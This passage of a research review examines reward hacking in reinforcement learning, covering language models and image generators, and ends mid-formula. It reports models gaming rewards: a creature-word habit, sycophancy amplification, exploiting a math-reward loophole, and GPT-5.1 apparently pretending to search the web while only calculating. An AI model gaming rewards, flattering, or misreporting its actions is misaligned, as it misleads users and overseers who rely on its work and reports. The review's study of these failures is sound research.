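OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later case, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The mentions became more common with GPT-5.4, mostly among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with it as without it.

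OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, even though the reward applied only with them. OpenAI had also reused model outputs as training examples, which further reinforced the habit in later models. It removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and kept the habit.

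The policy learned to use a particular token that raised its score for no good reason. It came across the word while writing playful prose, whereas an attacker might look for one by trying every token in the vocabulary. Mentioning a goblin in a metaphor does little harm, though, and it is unclear from the post whether a trained reward model or a prompted language model produced the Nerdy score.

After users and employees noticed the habit, OpenAI found the cause by comparing rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could let developers detect such habits earlier.

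### Why discreteness does not prevent fluent exploits

Tokens are discrete, but the probabilities a policy gives them are continuous. A language model can't write a word halfway between "good" and "great", but it can raise the probability of "great" from 10% to 11%. Policy-gradient training makes this kind of change. As long as the policy sometimes writes an answer that the reward model overrates, training can make that answer more common in arbitrarily small steps, without having to follow a path through embedding space.

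Length is an example of how small these changes can be. Suppose a model has a 1% probability of ending its answer after each token, so its answers average 100 tokens, like those of the WebGPT model before PPO training. Reducing this probability to 0.43% raises the average to 230 tokens, the average after PPO training. In this toy model, the KL divergence over the whole answer is only 0.47 nats. The real figure would be higher, because real answers vary less in length and extra text needs content, but it would still be far below the figure for a nonsense string.

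A slight preference in the data can also become a strong tendency in the trained model. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature was about 6 percentage points, which means an answer with the feature wins about 56% of the time, other things being equal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24 points. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of such an answer by $e^{0.24/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight of the KL penalty. If 10% of the base model's answers have the feature, the share rises to about 55% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.04$, the value that Singhal and colleagues used. Modest effects in preference data are therefore compatible with marked sycophancy in a trained model. This calculation assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that no other feature counteracts the effect, although the best-of-32 results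 show that one sometimes does.

Best-of-n sampling amplifies such features without any training. If 5% of the base model's answers flatter the user and the reward model always ranks flattery highest, the top-ranked of 32 answers will be flattering 81% of the time.

Language models can exploit reward models with strange text as well as fluent text. Lambert's course slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback list repeated rare tokens, along with verbose and confident answers, as ways to game reward models. A policy can learn to repeat tokens if it already does so occasionally and the reward model scores the output well.

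### Cheating on programmed checks

Many language models now also learn from rewards that a program calculates. The program may compare a final answer with the correct one or run tests on code. It contains no network trained on human preferences, so there are no learned scores to exploit, but its checks may be incomplete or have a loophole.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. Within about 50 steps, the average reward approached 0.9 out of 1. On tests without the loophole, the model's score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data, and reached zero after two. A small KL penalty did not prevent this decline, but restricting weight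 changes to directions learned from clean examples did, and the model scored 0.51 to 0.53 after two passes.

A faulty reward can have a similar effect in a commercial model. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes a passage, attributed to OpenAI, about a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. According to the passage, GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and this made up most of the model's deceptive behavior in deployment.

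Both cases show that policies that write discrete tokens can exploit flaws in how developers score them. Neither is evidence that learned text reward models are weak, because a loophole in a test would exist even if every reward model judged text perfectly.

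## Are image reward models exploited when the optimizer cannot use their gradients?

Image reward models have a reputation for being easy to exploit. If that is because image generators are trained with the reward model's gradients, and not because their outputs are pixels, exploitation should be rarer or milder when a generator is trained only on scores, as language models usually are.

### Fine-tuning with gradients and with scores

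A diffusion model turns random noise $x_T$ into a finished picture $x_0$ for a caption $c$ in $T$ denoising steps. Reward-gradient methods follow

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0,c)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} R(x_0,c)\right]$$

The last factor is the reward gradient at the finished picture, which the factor before it converts into changes to the generator's parameters $\phi$. Carrying the gradient back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and the two best-known methods avoid this in different ways. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain that DRaFT can carry the gradient back through only the last few steps. ReFL picks a random step partway through denoising and differentiates only that one, because the reward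 there already indicates the final score fairly well.

DDPO, a policy-gradient method, needs only the score. It treats each denoising step as a decision: the generator calculates a mean $\mu$ and adds Gaussian noise to it, which gives the next, slightly cleaner picture. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, write the update as

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0,c)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x_0,c) \sum_{t} \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\right]$$

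In practice, training first subtracts the average score from each picture's score. If the random noise at some step happened to make a patch of sky bluer, and the finished picture scored above average, training shifts the mean for that step toward blue, even if the sky had no effect on the score. Identifying which changes helped requires averaging over many pictures.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 remove noise by a deterministic rule, which leaves no random choices to reinforce. Flow-GRPO puts some randomness back into each step. It draws a group of pictures for each caption, calculates each picture's advantage $A$ relative to its group, as GRPO does for text, and maximizes

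$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w_t A,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\Big], \qquad w_t = \frac{p_\phi(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}$$

The ratio $w_t$ is the probability that the current generator takes a step, divided by the probability of that step when the image was generated. Clipping discourages large changes to the generator, because once a step from a good image has become $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, making it even more likely does not increase the training objective.

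### The case against the gradient

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues proposed the hypothesis that direct access to reward gradients encourages exploitation. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, they were referring to ReFL and DRaFT. Their 2024 paper shows images from both methods that are crowded with detail and covered in high-frequency noise, which looks like fine speckle.

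Kim and Sim attribute exploitation to the steep slopes of reward models, where the gradient leads a generator to images whose scores are least reliable. Their method, RSA-FT, shifts each finished image in the direction that lowers its score fastest and takes the gradient there. It perturbs the generator's weights in the same way. An image that scores well only on a narrow peak then loses most of its advantage. They tested RSA-FT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several reward-gradient methods, including AlignProp, using HPSv2 as the training reward. AlignProp alone raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT, it reached 32.02 on HPSv2 and 21.53 on PickScore.

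These results fit the explanation but do not establish it. The remedy raised the training score by much more than AlignProp had on its own, so it may just make optimization work better. ReFL, without any remedy, raised HPSv2 to 34.95 and also improved the scores from both other reward models, so following the gradient does not always cause harm that these measures detect. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters, but they consider it too small to be conclusive. The main limitation is that they tested only reward-gradient methods, so their results can't show that a generator trained on scores alone would avoid the peaks.

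*Explore or Converge?* (2026) offers a rival explanation. It attributes the problem to sending one reward signal back through every denoising step, although early and late steps do different work. The paper is about backpropagated rewards, but DDPO and Flow-GRPO also credit every step with the final score, so they should be vulnerable too if this explanation is right.

### Exploitation from scores alone

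Image reward models are exploited even when the optimizer cannot use their gradients. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two automatic rewards. One uses optical character recognition (OCR) to check whether a picture contains the requested text. The other, GenEval, checks the number, color and position of objects. They scored the pictures with HPSv3, a reward model not used in training, and measured variety by how much pictures for the same caption differed. Before training, the generator scored 9.70 on HPSv3 and 21.84 on variety.

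| Training | Training reward, before and after | HPSv3 after | Variety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, no KL penalty | 0.58, 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| OCR, KL penalty | 0.58, 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.58, 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.63, 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.63, 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.63, 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the training reward rose steeply while HPSv3 and variety fell. An ordinary KL penalty prevented these declines but limited the gain in reward. GARDO, the method He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures that the training reward ranks far higher than two other reward models do. This kept most of the gain in reward and most of the quality.

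He and colleagues also found that training on scores can magnify trivial differences. GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, so if all 24 pictures in a group score within a few thousandths of a point of one another, those differences count as much as differences of half a point would. The generator then learns from what may be noise in the reward. Removing the division raised the HPSv3 score after OCR training from 8.11 to 8.32, recovering a small part of what had been lost.

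HPSv3 is itself only a proxy for human judgment. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge pictures from four versions of FLUX.1: the original, two from different stages of Flow-GRPO training on an OCR reward, and one trained with their own method, GDRO. Each person saw 20 sets of four pictures and chose the best in each set for text accuracy, match to the caption and general quality.

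| Version (OCR score) | Best text | Best match to caption | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 (0.58) | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie among the trained versions | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

As Flow-GRPO's score rose from 0.87 to 0.95, its share of the votes for quality fell by more than half, and people mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained versions. The OCR network has trouble reading slanted writing that people read easily, and Flow-GRPO learned to print the words large and straight. In one case, a map became a giant banner with no map features left.

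GDRO also learns from scores alone, but it trains on images that the original generator produced in advance. At the same OCR score, its images received almost twice as many votes for quality as Flow-GRPO's. Two methods that don't use reward gradients can therefore reach the same score but damage image quality by very different amounts.

### A brake that fails

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, blame much of Flow-GRPO's exploitation on its clipping. Suppose that training has moved the mean of a denoising step by $k$ times the standard deviation of the noise. For a step that the old generator took, the ratio is

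$$w = e^{\,kz - k^2/2}$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The ratio exceeds 1 only if $z > k/2$, which happens 48% of the time when $k = 0.1$ but only 2% of the time when $k = 4$. Pictures reach such values quickly, because all their numbers count together. If a generator works on 16,384 numbers and each mean moves by just 3% of the noise's standard deviation, $k$ is $0.03 \times \sqrt{16{,}384} \approx 3.8$. Steps from good pictures then hardly ever reach the upper limit, and training goes on reinforcing them unchecked. When the researchers counted, Flow-GRPO had clipped no steps at all at the upper limit.

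They attribute this to image generators having Gaussian probabilities where language models have token probabilities, which would make it a disadvantage of continuous outputs. However, the average of $\log w$ is negative for tokens too, because it equals minus the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. Scale probably matters more, since language models usually have a separate ratio for each token, while an image generator has a single ratio for thousands of numbers.

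GRPO-Guard rescales the ratios so that they center on 1 and vary about equally at every step. It also evens out the gradients between steps, and it leaves the reward unchanged. In a comparison of 100 pairs of pictures in the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, people clearly preferred the corrected version to the baselines, both for image quality and overall. So part of the apparent weakness of image rewards is a fault in the optimizer, which researchers borrowed from text.

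Another family of reward-query methods avoids these ratios. It adds fresh noise to finished pictures and trains the generator to restore the high-scoring ones. These methods compare the generator with a reference model that they update from time to time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, describe a different risk with this approach. If the reference follows the generator too closely, each round permits a little more drift and exploitation can build up. They therefore penalize distance from a fixed copy of the original generator.

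### Preference models and random search

OCR and GenEval each use recognition networks to measure one narrow property. They are not reward models in the strict sense, because they were not trained on human preferences. A generator that raises its OCR score by covering a picture in huge letters is much like a language model that finds a loophole in a programmed test.

With trained reward models, exploitation from scores alone seems milder, though the evidence is thinner. The *GRPO-Guard* supplement reports only "relatively minor reward hacking" from training on PickScore. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a training method that uses a critic. Preference rewards pushed the generator toward recurring styles, colors and templates, while automatic checks typically did worse damage, such as missing or simplified backgrounds. However, in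 *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, models trained under a wide range of rewards produced unrealistic images full of artifacts.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used scores to select images without training anything. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the finished picture, so they applied best-of-n to images by drawing many starting noises, scoring the resulting pictures and keeping the best.

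Ma and colleagues first did this with a generator for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, and kept the pictures that an image classifier assigned most confidently to the intended class. As the number of candidates per picture rose to 256, individual pictures kept improving, but beyond a certain point the set as a whole resembled real photographs less. Precision, which measures how realistic the pictures are, went up, while recall, which measures how much of the variety of real photographs they cover, went down. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". Its main symptom was lost variety, and the pictures showed no adversarial noise.

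The next experiment used FLUX.1 to generate pictures and selected among them with models trained on human judgments or on captions. Selecting for a predictor of aesthetic ratings raised its score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore, a measure of how well a picture fits its caption, from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting for CLIPScore raised it to 0.82 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. Selecting for ImageReward lowered neither score. A language model that graded the pictures out of 100 gave the originals 84.3 and all three selections between 86.0 and 87.1, so by that measure the search helped even when it overfitted to one scoring model.

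The searches were also short. Each was limited to 2,880 evaluations of the generator, enough for 96 candidates at 30 evaluations per picture, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats. In the text experiments of Gao and colleagues, gold scores often kept rising well beyond that divergence. Ma and colleagues stress that search leaves the generator unchanged, so it could have produced each picture anyway.

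A further experiment on ImageNet compared two ways of improving the starting noise step by step. Zero-order search tries a few nearby noises and moves to the best. First-order search differentiates the classifier's score through the entire denoising process and follows the gradient, which takes roughly three times as much compute per step. The gradient gave faster progress early on but no significant advantage as the researchers used more compute. This counts against the idea that gradients always make optimization much more powerful. But the researchers rescaled the noise after each gradient step to keep it typical of the generator's usual input, and they measured image quality, not susceptibility to exploitation. Gradients might still do more harm when they can change the generator's weights and lead it to produce images it would never have produced otherwise.

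### Comparing methods at the same score

The fairest test of the gradient hypothesis would be to train one generator on one reward model with and without the reward model's gradients, stop both runs at the same score, and ask people which pictures are better. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues came close to this. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with their own version of DDPO and four other methods, using the same 1.5 million captions. Raters then compared pictures for 400 captions, with five raters per pair.

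| Method | Uses reward gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.17 | 5.78 | – |
| Their version of DDPO | No | 0.85 | 5.92 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.44 | 5.82 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.82 | 5.65 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.29 | 5.85 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.34 | 5.88 | 5 |

DRaFT and the DDPO variant, which does not use the reward model's gradients, ended with almost the same ImageReward score. As the hypothesis predicts, DRaFT's aesthetic score fell while the DDPO variant's rose, and people preferred the DDPO variant's pictures.

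This is not an adequate test, however, because the DDPO variant also kept training on the generator's original data, which the researchers added specifically to prevent over-optimization. That alone could account for the better pictures. The rest of the ranking doesn't match the use of gradients either. RAFT, which retrains the generator on its own highest-scoring pictures and needs only scores, diverged and came last. ReFL can't be compared directly, because its score went much higher than any other. Two methods can also differ greatly in human votes at a matched score when neither uses a gradient, as Flow-GRPO and GDRO did. A convincing comparison would need the same safeguards for both methods and human ratings at several scores during training.

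### Do the exploits look different?

In the published examples, the type of flaw in the images doesn't consistently match whether the optimizer used reward gradients or only scores. Gradients act on individual pixels, so one might expect them to leave noise and odd textures, while training on scores might be expected to produce oversaturated pictures in a stock style.

Reward gradients produce the speckle that Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues illustrate, but they can also make pictures more alike. Jena and colleagues, who used DRaFT with PickScore and HPSv2, describe pictures that turned cartoonish and dreamlike even when the caption asked for a photo. In one example, an astronaut on a unicorn, the fine-tuned generator repeated much the same pose and background every time. Training on scores alone also produces both noise and uniformity. He and colleagues found noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds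 and ripples along the edges of objects. *GRPO-Guard* examines what an exploiting generator did at each stage of denoising. In the early steps, the generator settled too soon on a plain layout, such as a dog and a table with nothing around them, and in the last steps it left noise that the original model would have removed.

Some of the differences that do exist may come from which denoising steps each method trains. Jena and colleagues show that early steps decide what kind of picture emerges and late steps fill in fine detail. A version of DRaFT that differentiates only the last steps therefore affects texture most directly, whereas Flow-GRPO also reinforces the steps that set the layout. The separation can't be complete, because all steps share the same weights, so a change made for the last step also affects the others.

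People can see what is wrong with these pictures, and hardly any of the flaws resemble the invisible perturbations that fool image classifiers. Most of the pictures still have a recognizable subject, so they are closer to a language model's padded or flattering answers than to gibberish.

### A proof that variety collapses

Image generators lose variety under every kind of optimizer, and Jena and colleagues prove that unrestricted training must lead to this. If a generator can produce any distribution of pictures for a caption, its average score can't exceed the score of the best-scoring picture. It reaches that maximum only by producing that picture every time, or any mixture of the top pictures if several tie. The result holds for every reward function and every method of fine-tuning.

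It also explains why the earlier DRaFT paper could not prevent collapse by randomly switching off more than 95% of the reward model's units during training. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over these random versions just creates another reward function, which has its own highest-scoring picture.

They call their result the inevitability of reward hacking, and conclude that hacking is not due to deficiencies in the reward. This is true only if reward hacking means loss of variety. With a perfect reward model, the one remaining picture would be the best possible one for its caption, so the score would not have risen at the expense of quality. Variety is lost because a reward for single pictures can't measure how varied a set of them is. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues addressed one case of this by scoring whole batches on how evenly they represented different skin tones.

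The proof also assumes that the generator isn't penalized for moving away from its original distribution. If two pictures are equally likely at first and score 1.00 and 0.99, the best policy without a penalty always draws the first. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the first becomes only $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$ times as likely as the second, a split of about 52 to 48. The right penalty is hard to find in practice. In experiments by Jena and colleagues, a weight of 10 worked well for the larger generator SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

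The proof also doesn't show how quickly a real generator would approach collapse, or whether it would produce good or bad pictures on the way. It doesn't use pixels or reward gradients, and the same argument applies to a language model that always gives its highest-scoring answer. The proof therefore can't explain why images would be easier to exploit than text.

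## What happens when images are built from tokens, or text is optimized with reward gradients?

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey, describes image reward models as more susceptible to reward hacking. Such claims usually rest on comparisons between text made of tokens and images made of continuous values, which can't separate the effect of discreteness from other differences between text and images. Two less common kinds of generator can help: image generators that choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as language models do, and language models that can use a reward model's gradients. If discreteness protects text, it should also protect images built from tokens. If text is safe mainly because optimizers rarely use reward gradients, it should become easier to exploit when they do.

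### How a picture becomes a string of tokens

An image tokenizer starts with an encoder, a network that shrinks a picture to a small grid of vectors. A quantizer then replaces each vector with the nearest one in a codebook, a fixed list that the tokenizer learned earlier. For example, if the codebook is (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the vector (3, 1) becomes (4, 0). That is the second entry, so the token is 2. A decoder network can turn the grid of codebook vectors back into pixels.

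The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It picks the tokens one after another, usually row by row from the top left, and gives a picture $x$ for a caption $c$ the probability

$$p(x|c) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \,|\, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, c)$$

Policy-gradient training can therefore use the same method as for text.

Building images from tokens also removes most of the extra capacity that pixels give an exploit compared with text. If each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 384 by 384 pixels has 576 tokens. With a codebook of 16,384 entries, each token carries 14 bits, so the picture has about 8,100 bits. The raw pixels have 3.5 million, and a text of 300 tokens has about 4,700.

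Image tokens only partly resemble text, however. *STAGE* (Ma, Qiu et al., 2025) points out that they are discrete but represent continuous visual content. Two different tokens may have nearly the same codebook vector and produce nearly the same patch of grass, whereas replacing "good" with "grape" changes a sentence's meaning. The reward model also receives the decoded pixels, not the tokens. Experiments with token-based generators can therefore show whether discrete outputs keep a policy from finding exploits, but not whether discrete inputs would make a reward model more robust.

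### Artifacts under every reward

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the token-based image generator Janus-Pro on scores alone, with about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning under each of four rewards. HPS predicts human preferences, GDino uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, and ORM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its caption. The fourth combines HPS and GDino.

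Training mostly raised the score it optimized and closely related ones. With GDino or ORM as the reward, scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. With HPS, the aesthetic score rose, but measures of whether the picture matched its caption fell, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore and two other general measures didn't rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS and GDino made training more stable but did not remove the problem.

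The images reflected what each reward measured. HPS led to oversaturated colors, while GDino and ORM led to plain scenes centered on one object. All four rewards also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether reward models detect such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one that people judged to contain artifacts. The table shows each scorer's accuracy, which is how often it preferred the clean picture, counting a tie as half.

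| Scorer | Preferred clean | Tie | Preferred flawed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

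Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.035 for 202 pairs, so HPS did no better than chance. MANIQA, which rates image quality, tended to score the flawed pictures higher, while GDino and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score. The rewards used in training seem insensitive to artifacts more than biased toward them. Warping a racket doesn't raise the score, but it is penalized so little that training can still favor a change that raises the score and happens to warp one.

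ArtifactReward is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure improves the wording of the question using about 200 labeled pictures. The researchers then added this score to each training reward. GPT-4o judged the realism of the resulting pictures on WISE, a benchmark of captions that require general knowledge:

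| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

These results are mixed rather than a general decline. All four rewards raised judged realism for the 1-billion-parameter model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, HPS and GDino lowered it, while ORM and the combination raised it slightly. On another benchmark, HPS training slightly lowered a faithfulness score at both sizes. The paper documents the artifacts well, but its benchmarks all use models as judges, so it doesn't establish how much the artifacts harm the images overall for human viewers.

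### Other token-based generators

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AR-GRPO*, found a clearer conflict between score and quality. They trained LlamaGen, whose codebook has 16,384 entries, using GRPO with a KL penalty. Their reward summed CLIP, HPSv2, MANIQA and a vision-language model's judgment of realism. They included the last because the other scorers may overlook artifacts. The reward kept rising, but the pictures got worse in the later stages of training, which they call "significant reward hacking problems". They therefore evaluated early versions of the generator, after 100 steps for pictures of a given class and 300 steps for pictures from captions.

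The early versions were better in several ways. For pictures generated from captions, PickScore rose from 0.737 to 0.769, even though it was not part of the reward. For pictures of a given class, the smallest generator's precision rose from 0.84 to 0.86 while its recall fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its pictures were therefore more realistic but less varied. Without the KL penalty, precision reached 0.88 and recall fell to 0.32. This resembles the overoptimization of text reward models, where quality also rises before it falls, but Yuan and colleagues did not trace the whole curve with one gold measure throughout training.

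Ma, Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on GenEval, the automatic check of objects, colors and positions. Ordinary GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered ImageReward from 0.76 to 0.67. Late in training, particularly with large updates or a weak KL penalty, the generator lost some of its ability to draw objects such as bicycles with the right structure. Yet scores on T2I-CompBench, a separate test of how well pictures match complex captions, mostly improved, so the model got better at following captions even as it exploited the reward.

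The STAGE paper attributes part of the damage to similar image tokens appearing in both high- and low-scoring pictures. Suppose two pictures for the same caption show a dog on grass, and only one scores above average. GRPO makes every token of the better picture more likely and every token of the worse one less likely, even though the grass looks the same in both. These opposing updates to the grass disturb what the generator has already learned without improving the dog. STAGE compares codebook vectors at the same position in pictures whose scores lie on opposite sides of the average, and shrinks the update where the vectors are similar. It also gives the best pictures an extra reward when the generator stays about as uncertain in its token choices as the original model.

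With both changes, GenEval reached 0.88 and ImageReward 0.80, above the original model's scores. Some of the exploitation under ordinary GRPO therefore came from how the optimizer assigned credit. The choice of reward also mattered. When the researchers trained on a mixture of HPS, an object detector and a model that answers questions about pictures, even ordinary GRPO raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 0.93.

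Training on reward scores can also improve a token-based image generator. In *X-Omni*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such generators produce poor images partly because each wrong token makes later errors more likely. The decoder is also trained on tokens from real images, which differ from those the policy generates. GRPO addresses both problems because it scores finished images decoded from the policy's own tokens. The researchers rewarded human preference, overall quality, agreement with the caption and legible text. As training continued, the images looked better, followed instructions more closely and contained more accurate text.

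This success doesn't show that tokens prevent exploitation, because X-Omni's design differs in other ways. Its tokens describe the content of a picture, and a diffusion model based on FLUX.1 fills in the pixels. This decoder may keep textures natural even when the policy chooses odd tokens. Combining four rewards may also have made each one harder to exploit, although LlamaGen's combined reward did not prevent exploitation.

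### Tokens can make search easier

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, left the generator unchanged and searched for token sequences with high scores. Their generator, Infinity-2B, builds a picture in 13 stages from coarse to fine and chooses all the tokens of a stage at once. They used beam search, which works as follows:

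1. Keep a small number of partial pictures, say three.
2. Try several continuations of each, say ten.
3. Complete all 30 pictures and score them.
4. Keep the partial versions of the best three and move on to the next stage.

The search used only scores, but it still overfitted to the scorer. With 390 images per caption, selecting for an aesthetic score raised that score from 6.06 to 7.75 but lowered CLIPScore, which measures fit to the caption, from 0.71 to 0.67. Selecting for CLIPScore raised it to 0.86 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.86. Selecting for ImageReward raised it from 0.94 to 1.68 without lowering either other score. Searches over FLUX.1, which works with continuous values, had similar side effects.

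Riise and colleagues argue that discrete tokens make search more effective because it can drop poor candidates early and reuse the generation stages that several images share. Beam search used 2,730 network runs to score 390 images, while random search used 5,070. If they are right, discreteness helps an optimizer find high-scoring outputs, whether or not those outputs are good.

The comparison with FLUX.1 is weak evidence for this. Beam search raised Infinity's aesthetic score by 1.69 points, compared with 0.59 for the search over FLUX.1. But choosing the best of 54 random pictures from Infinity raised it by 0.86, more than choosing the best of 96 from FLUX.1, so some of the difference must come from the generators themselves. Reusing shared stages also doesn't require tokens, only that a picture is built in steps. According to Liu and colleagues, the TreeGRPO method branches a diffusion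 model's denoising process from shared intermediate pictures and speeds up training 2.4 times.

### Discretizing the input of an image classifier

Researchers have also tried to protect image classifiers by making their inputs discrete. This tests more directly whether discreteness can make a scoring network robust, though a classifier is not a reward model. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds it exceeds. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, a brightness of 0.63 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere, and an ordinary gradient attack cannot use it to choose a change.

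Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way around this. Their attack used the real encoding to calculate the classifier's output and a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. The approximate gradient was good enough to find inputs that fooled the classifier, so the encoding had hidden the gradient without removing those inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the encoding combined with training on attacked images had appeared to keep 80% accuracy when an attacker could change each value by about 8 of its 256 levels. The new attack reduced this to 30%, less than a similar classifier achieved without the encoding. With the encoding alone, accuracy fell to zero.

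Rounding pixel values does little to protect ordinary photographs from attack. With 16 evenly spaced levels, neighboring thresholds are 0.0625 apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 0.031 can push about half of them up across a threshold and about half down, so an attacker still has thousands of useful changes to choose from. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) found that discretization works on simple images such as handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white, but gives little protection against strong attacks on more complex ones. They concluded that it is unlikely to work on any but the simplest datasets.

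These results show that an attack can fail because it lacks a usable gradient rather than because the network is robust. The remedy also applies to text, since an optimizer can score real tokens and still calculate a gradient as if the input were continuous. But word embeddings are much farther apart than brightness levels, so the results don't prove that discreteness is useless in text.

### Sending reward gradients into text

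Tejaswi and colleagues work with diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. For each blank, the model gives a probability $q_k$ to every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The simplest way to differentiate the reward is to give the reward model the average embedding described earlier,

$$e_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k q_k E_k$$

where $E_k$ is the reward model's embedding of token $k$.

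Gumbel-softmax makes this blend resemble a randomly chosen token. *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* (2024), which uses it to train networks that exchange messages, gives the weight of token $i$ as

$$v_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log q_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log q_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

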